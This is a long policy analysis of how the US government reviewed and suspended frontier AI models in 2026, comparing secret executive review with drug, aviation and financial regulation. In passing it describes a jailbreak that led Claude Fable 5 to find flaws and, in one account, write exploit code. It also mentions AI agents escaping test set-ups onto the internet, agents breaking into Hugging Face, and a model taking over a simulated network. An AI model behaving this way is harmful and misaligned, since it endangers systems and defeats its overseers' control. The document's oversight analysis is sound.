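Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose ability to attack computer systems passes a set threshold
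- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen important computer systems.

The 30 days therefore come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can decline to take part, or can take part and release the model even after the testers raise serious concerns. The order is weaker in this respect than even the 1938 drug law, which allowed the FDA to object.

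However, section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves the authority other laws already give government departments. The Commerce Department used one of those laws against Anthropic ten days later.

### Who tests the models, and what they publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, had been responsible for most of the government's testing. It had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A think tank cited by Federal News Network put CAISI's staff at about 30 and its funding since 2024 at $30 million. The FDA's budget for 2024 alone was 240 times that amount, although the FDA has far more products to review.

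The June order gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are covered. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for designing the tests and the framework. Officials must consult the Commerce Secretary, but the order does not name CAISI.

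The tests in the order measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing a biological virus would fall below the threshold, unless the framework went further than the order required.

Outsiders can learn very little about the results. The order classifies the testing process, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

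The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests and the details of a model's attacks secret. Developers could train their models to pass published tests, and a detailed account of what a model did in them could help criminals. But it is harder to see how a criminal would benefit from knowing who reviews a model, how long the reviewers have, or what a developer can do if it thinks they have made a mistake.

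### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In early June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-type model for the general public. Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Anthropic planned to give Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

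Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its power over exports. American export law covers technology as well as goods, and treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The department can therefore require a licence before a company lets a foreign engineer in California use its software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they now need systems to check their users' nationality.

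The power was poorly suited to the problem. The directive did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but an American criminal who got past the model's safeguards would be as dangerous as a foreign one. The directive protected the public from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American and which were foreign.

The directive did not explain the government's concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company that someone had found a jailbreak. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

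TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, and that in one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. That account sounds more serious than Anthropic's, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which is more accurate.

Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is the right kind of argument. A trick that gives criminals only what they could already get from another product does little harm, just as a new drug's known side effect matters less if patients already take an older drug with the same one. But the comparison covers only the flaws the company saw. Fable 5 was more capable than GPT-5.5, since it would otherwise have had little need for extra safeguards. The wording that got it to repair simple flaws might also have worked on difficult ones, and someone would have had to test whether it did.

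Anthropic had let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours on the attacks. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were inevitable, because no developer knows how to prevent them all. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could not release any new models.

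### The return of Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks of talks followed, in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. That order of release makes sense if the government trusted the partners more than the safeguards.

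Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after his department evaluated the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. "A license is no longer required", he wrote in the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had therefore required a licence for an AI model in the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming any such requirement. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

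To satisfy the government, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security issues proactively, according to DW, which cites a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. The company also added a program to block dangerous requests, which also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports Anthropic's statement that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own results would be better evidence than the company's summary of them.

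OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during these talks. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, it would first preview the model to selected partners the government had approved, then release it more widely in the following weeks. Wingrove and Metz attribute this to government pressure. They do not report any legal order, and after Fable 5 the administration may not have needed one. Officials were still designing the voluntary framework, which was due in August.

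### A framework that nobody outside could read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, and presented it to companies at a meeting the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document. The order classified the tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. The companies at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document, so they had to rely on memory.

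People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose risks to national security. Those risks could include more than hacking, but the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several government offices take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which would avoid approving one version and selling another.

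The framework exempts open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, so open models need checking before release more than any others. The exemption did less harm in 2026 than it might later, because the best open models were still behind the best closed ones. The government also had a political reason for the exemption, since many American companies build on open models and did not want new restrictions.

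By September the companies still did not know how to start a review, who would see their models, or exactly which models the framework covered, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling the industry, "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

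Secrecy might also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) mentions another worry, that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A security company that receives a new model a month before its rivals can sell better protection during that month, and the government had published no criteria for choosing which companies would get early access.

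### Was this worse than an FDA for AI?

After Fable 5 returned, the Cato Institute argued that the government had created "a licensing system in disguise" that was in some ways worse than a formal one. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, which it expects would be slow and open to political abuse. But it says the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, follow an established process and answer to Congress. It objects that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

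The table compares drug review with the two ways in which the government dealt with AI models in 2026.

| | Drug review | Voluntary framework | Suspension of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public laws, rules and guidance | Classified threshold, unpublished framework | None published |
| Reasons | Written reasons to the company, many of them published | The order does not require any | No details in the directive, and a spoken explanation |
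| Deadline | A target of six or ten months for most new drugs | Up to 30 days of access | None announced |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | The order creates no enforceable rights | Private talks |

Cato is mostly right about the standard. The government could have required, for example, that skilled testers fail to get a working attack out of Fable 5 in 500 hours of trying. Anthropic would then have known what to fix, and other developers could have measured their own models against the same target. OpenAI and Google can see from the conditions for Fable 5's return that new safeguards and a promise of cooperation were enough in one case, but not how good their own safeguards have to be.

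The FDA is less predictable than this comparison suggests. Its rule that a drug's benefits must outweigh its risks leaves a lot to judgement, and the agency changed its grounds for approving Aduhelm in about three weeks. But critics of that decision could read the FDA's own reviews, and nothing comparable was available to critics of the Fable 5 suspension.

Comparing an emergency with an ordinary review is also somewhat unfair. A government that learns of a serious danger in a product already on sale cannot take ten months to respond. Drug law also has an emergency power, which lets the US health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard to public health. In 1977 the secretary used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. But the secretary must give the company prompt notice and the chance of a quick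 hearing. Anthropic had much less protection, because the main export control law, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies.

Anthropic worked with the government on testing Fable 5 for weeks before the launch, and the government suspended the model anyway. Cato goes too far when it concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. Its cooperation did not protect it, which may be a worse problem for a voluntary system. Drug companies put up with the FDA's demands partly because approval gives them a dependable right to sell. If passing a voluntary review does not make a sudden ban less likely, AI companies have less reason to take part.

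It is harder to judge whether the government was punishing Anthropic. The two had been in conflict since February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it asked for limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, wrote that he could not tell whether the suspension was an attack on the company or extreme concern for national security. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it by advertising how dangerous its models were. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Because the government did not publish its reasons, people could not check them, and even a justified suspension would have looked suspicious. Many decisions like that would damage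 an agency that relies on its reputation, as the FDA does.

"Worse" also depends on what one counts. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, a far shorter delay than an FDA review would cause. But a delay before release does less harm per day than a sudden removal, because nobody depends on the product yet. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 on a Friday evening, and its customers had no warning. A company that knows a review will take 30 days can plan its launch around it.

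### What the government and the companies wanted

Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's handling of Fable 5, saying that in two weeks it had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The White House responded to criticism of the framework by saying it was still working with the industry to implement it.

The companies mostly accepted government oversight. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to how the government had made the decision. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit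 models* suggests that business interests played a part as well as safety, because large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than small ones. After June, the companies had another reason to want a law, because a fixed procedure would have made an overnight ban less likely. The government could still have used its export powers to impose one unless Congress also limited those powers.

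### The September accord and the end of the year

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

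The accord is a form of auditing. An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and might have noticed the careless test set-ups that let AI agents escape onto the internet in the summer. But nobody has to approve a model before release, and the rules a company follows could be weak. The accord also left open questions from the Fable 5 case, such as what level of danger justifies a suspension and how a company can contest one.

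Criticism of the June order continued in October, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that government-funded research centres check the assessments. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, and they already do classified work, so they could review the tests without making them public. The paper also called for published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

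The review was still voluntary on 17 November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer called for a law to make it compulsory, according to MeriTalk. He and a Republican colleague had introduced a bill a week earlier, and it was waiting in committee. Gottheimer argued that private testers could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

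## Competing designs for an AI certifying body

Gottheimer's bill was one of several rival plans in 2026 for a body that would check frontier models. AI executives wrote some and members of Congress wrote others. Unlike the June order, most would eventually make testing compulsory, but they differed over who should run the tests and who should be able to stop a release.

### An industry-funded standards body

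Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA makes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and watches for market manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its member firms fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it.

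AI companies would probably pay most of the new body's costs, because Hassabis thinks it needs enough money to attract leading researchers and run large-scale tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier-class". The body would then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every three months at first.

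Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) leads with this power. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, so a body under federal oversight would be useful to them.

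The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan within a day or so, TechCentral reported. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more skeptical of the voluntary stage, noting that international financial standards worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced real penalties. Most firms that sell securities to the American public also have to join FINRA, whereas Hassabis's body would at first have FINRA's source of funding but not its legal power.

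Congress would probably have to supply that power. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, according to Fortune (2026). Unless the SEC supervised AI testing, which is far from its usual work, Congress would have to give another agency similar authority. The Constitution also limits what a private body can do. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body's decision to block a model would probably need similar review.

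### An agency modelled on aviation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to have the final say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and bases his proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this power, which the government would have from the first day, with Hassabis's proposal, which would start out voluntary.

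Amodei thinks governments may eventually need stricter rules than these if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a more detailed plan published alongside the essay, would require Anthropic and other large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models, and publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, the same as drug companies have for serious and unexpected side effects.

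The framework lists several ways to stop the agency from abusing its power. One would bar officials from acting on their own assessment of a model's risk. They would first have to show that the company had skipped a required step, that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or that the company's or evaluator's own assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would make it harder for an official to invent a danger in order to punish a company, but it would also give the evaluator much of the power. If agency staff noticed a danger that a competent evaluator had missed, they might have no grounds to act.

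Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. They probably do, since a company that already tests its models carefully loses little when its competitors have to do the same. However, the framework would not burden small competitors, because it exempts developers with yearly AI revenue of $500 million or less and a research budget of $1 billion or less.

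### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic said the draft would put its June framework into law, but the bill would make it harder to block a model than Amodei's essay suggested.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of serious harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Serious harm would mean over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or damage above $1 billion.

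The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the best argument for involving a judge. Anthropic could have told the court that other public models found the same software flaws, and the government would have had to produce its evidence. A judge might still have suspended the model, but customers would have had some warning and the public might have learned the reason for the suspension.

The main weakness of Anthropic's draft is that the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas a drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk, even if nobody had approved the model. Drug law has a similar test, "imminent hazard", but uses it only for the emergency suspension of a drug that has already passed a full review. A judge might reasonably decide that a 1 percent chance of a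 $1 trillion disaster was not imminent, even though the expected damage would be $10 billion.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act combines outside audits with emergency orders from the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).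 An emergency order would be faster than a lawsuit, but it would return the decision to the department that suspended Fable 5.

### Review by the NSA

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release and to describe each model's training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. A substantially modified model would need a new review, MeriTalk reports.

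The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. If it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model, just as a company could sell a drug under the 1938 law if the FDA had not objected by the deadline. Developers could therefore release models without a finished review when the NSA had a backlog. If the NSA had enough staff for four reviews in 60 days and received seven models, three could be released this way.

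The rule does stop officials from keeping a model off the market indefinitely by never deciding, which would leave the company with no stated reason to challenge. Congress could deal with both problems by keeping a model off the market while its review is overdue but letting the developer ask a judge to order a decision.

Two Senate plans would also give officials access to models. A bill that Senator Mark Warner released in July would make it compulsory to let the NSA examine a model, but according to King & Spalding, the NSA could only offer guidance and not require changes. The bill would also create an AI Risk Board within the government's standards institute (U.S. Senate, 2026). The other plan would create an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days of access.

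### Permission to train

The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would apply long before release. Companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The head of the department would decide what counted as advanced and could inspect companies' computers and data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

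This is the only plan here that fully addresses dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, such as theft or an agent escaping from a test. Its supporters can also argue that no test of a finished model is good enough if the model can hide its abilities. But the department would make most of its decisions before there was a model to test, so it would depend heavily on forecasts.

The bill also bans superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. GPT-6 Astra arguably met the second criterion when it took over a simulated company network. Which systems the ban covers therefore depends on how many of the criteria a system must meet, and how well.

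The table compares five of the plans. The column for Amodei's agency includes the details in Anthropic's June framework.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency | Anthropic's draft bill | American AI Security Act | Ban Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | The developer and registered evaluators | The NSA | A new department inspects developers |
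| Who decides? | The developer at first, then the body | The government | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The NSA, through its recommendations | The head of the department |
| Who pays? | Mostly AI companies | Government or a shared industry fund, among other options | Developers may pay their evaluators | The government | The government |
| What is the standard? | Passing the body's current tests | No unacceptable risk in four areas | No imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Carrying out the NSA's recommendations | A permit for advanced AI, and no superintelligence |
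| What if the deadline passes? | No rule proposed | No review deadline proposed | The model needs no approval | The developer may release the model | The developer cannot work without a permit |
| Do modified models return? | No rule proposed | The developer publishes a new report if the model is much more capable or less protected | Evaluators return periodically | Yes, after a substantial modification | The permit covers development itself |

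### Laws already in force

Governments that have passed laws on frontier AI have mostly not required developers to get approval before releasing a model. The European Union comes closest, but it still lets developers release general-purpose models without the European Commission's permission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from the developer of such a model, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

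American states rely on disclosure and audits. Illinois' SB 315 follows this approach, and Amodei lists it among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the private organisations and auditors that check AI systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest failed and those close to what companies already did became law. Such laws are easier to pass, but they change company practice less.

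### Expertise and independence

Hassabis has a good case for using the industry's money. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, and a government agency would struggle to match their salaries. Tests also need expensive computers. Since every leading developer would contribute, no company could threaten to leave for a more lenient regulator, as it could threaten to leave a private auditor for a more lenient one.

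But the industry could still have too much influence. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. If five AI companies shared the new body's costs equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and during the voluntary stage any of them could stop paying. The funding would be more secure if a law set the amount and made payment compulsory, as with the FDA's user fees.

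FINRA's record is mixed. According to a review it commissioned, FINRA received several warnings between 2003 and 2005 that investments sold by the financier Allen Stanford might be a fraud, but failed to stop the $7 billion scheme. The SEC, a government regulator, also received repeated warnings about Stanford and did not sue him until 2009.

The FAA, Amodei's choice, has the same problem, because it lets Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. They know the aircraft best, but two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. Investigators found that important FAA officials had not fully understood the software. An agency that relies on a company's expertise needs enough of its own to notice what the company has left out.

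In AI, a regulator would at first depend on companies even to design its tests. Hassabis would let companies help, then have the body develop its own secret tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar feature of another federal plan. It notes that no agreed methods exist for measuring risks such as loss of control, and objects to developing these methods "in conjunction with the firms being measured". Companies need to explain how their models work, but they should not have a vote on the passing score.

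### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This arrangement could grow faster than a government agency, because a regulator could license a dozen specialist companies while it was still hiring its own staff. Evaluators might also compete to develop better tests. The draft Great American AI Act would follow this approach and have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, license the auditors, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

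Banning payment by result isn't enough to make an auditor independent. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The fees did not depend on a favourable audit, but Andersen knew it could lose an important client. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding billions of dollars in debt.

Letting developers choose their evaluators makes the problem worse. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If a regulator assigned one of them at random, the review would miss the flaw 20 percent of the time. If the developer could approach all five in private and publish only the most favourable review, the chance that at least one had missed the flaw would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

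To prevent "evaluator shopping," Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before taking a job with a developer. The descriptions of the October draft do not mention random assignment.

Such measures worked in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In 2013, the economists reported that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory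 had met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less.

The repeated measurements may have been important because they could expose an auditor who lied. An AI regulator could likewise repeat a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. An evaluator who understated the chance of a catastrophe would be much harder to catch, since two honest experts might disagree about that chance by a factor of ten.

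### Secret reviews and published reasons

Gottheimer's best argument for the NSA is that its staff know things other testers don't. They break into foreign computer systems and may know which flaws foreign governments are trying to exploit. They can compare a model's output with classified weapons research that private companies aren't allowed to see. It is also harder for developers to train their models to pass secret tests.

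If the NSA certified AI models, the public would have to trust an agency that rarely explains its decisions. If it approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, outsiders could not tell whether it had missed the danger, accepted the risk or run out of time. The agency might also want to use a powerful hacking model for its own spying, which would give it a conflict of interest even though no company pays it.

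Anthropic's June framework offers a better compromise. A developer could remove trade secrets and dangerous details from its public report, but would have to mark each omission. The evaluator would read the full report and say publicly whether the omissions were justified. A government agency could similarly publish its standard, its decision and a summary of its reasons, while keeping the details of any attack classified. Judges already publish rulings in cases that involve secret evidence, which is another advantage of letting companies go to court.

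### One regulator or several

Companies argue that a single set of national rules would save them from having to comply with many slightly different ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes a letter warning against "fragmented oversight". The argument is strongest for audits, because having ten states examine the same model would add little safety. A national body could also hire experts that no single state could afford.

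Supporters of state laws reply that a federal regulator may be weak, or may lose much of its staff as the FDA did in 2025. If Congress had overridden state law, nobody else could step in. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws.

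Anthropic has taken both sides on whether federal rules should override state law. In its June framework, the company accepted this only in narrow areas, and only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures it proposed. Its October draft bill would replace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. A simple compromise is a federal minimum that states can exceed, although companies would still face different rules in different states.

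A second regulator would catch some dangerous models that the first missed, but it would also block some safe ones that the first approved. If either regulator could block a model, their errors were independent, and each had a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that both missed it would be 4 percent. But if each also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, the chance that the model was blocked would rise to 19 percent. Two regulators therefore make more sense for the few risks that could cause a catastrophe than for everything a model does.

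The federal government can also have too many regulators. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave the government's export powers in place, so a model could pass every test and still become unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did. Anthropic's draft addresses this by letting only the Commerce Department seek a suspension, and only from a judge. That restriction would make approval more dependable for companies, but it would prevent other agencies from acting if the Commerce Department ignored a danger.

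### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. This is fairer to American companies than testing only their products, and it covers open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The definition in Warner's July bill is particularly useful because it includes any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. A developer therefore could not avoid review by adding safeguards that users could easily remove from published weights.

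Anthropic's framework would not cover a company that published its weights for free, earned little from AI and spent $900 million a year on research, however dangerous its model was, because the company would fall below both financial thresholds. Anthropic says a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense, but the financial conditions could still exclude such a company.

None of these plans gives the United States much control over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights abroad. A regulator could stop American companies from selling services based on the model, but anyone could still download it. Gottheimer has proposed a narrower rule that would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. It might protect government data, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the models.

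Some developers also reject the idea that restrictions make people safer. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from giving many people access to AI. Defenders can then use the same models as attackers, and independent researchers can examine them. This argument is strong for models that help find and repair software flaws, but much weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates.

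Countries without frontier developers have a different complaint. An American body would in effect decide which models people in South Africa could use, but Hassabis's plan gives no African government a say. He hopes the American rules will lead to shared international standards. Foreign governments will probably want to help write those standards if they are to trust them.

### The proposals in December 2026

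The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. They had won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

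Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that the old Congress does not pass by early January, including Warner's bill and the American AI Security Act, which was still in committee in November. The Ban Superintelligence Act was gaining support among Democrats, but Wilkins was unsure whether moderates would vote for it. Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be running before the end of 2026, but Congress had not given any such body legal power. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's plan as an early, private draft.

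The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked on it with Obernolte, was rewriting it so it would override only weaker state laws. She was also adding audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz had been negotiating an AI bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar since before the election. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the bill would let the government block a model's release and let the company challenge the decision in court. The three senators had not agreed on who would run the tests, and they had not published the bill's text.

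On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports were among the leading ideas. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for every frontier developer, was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier.
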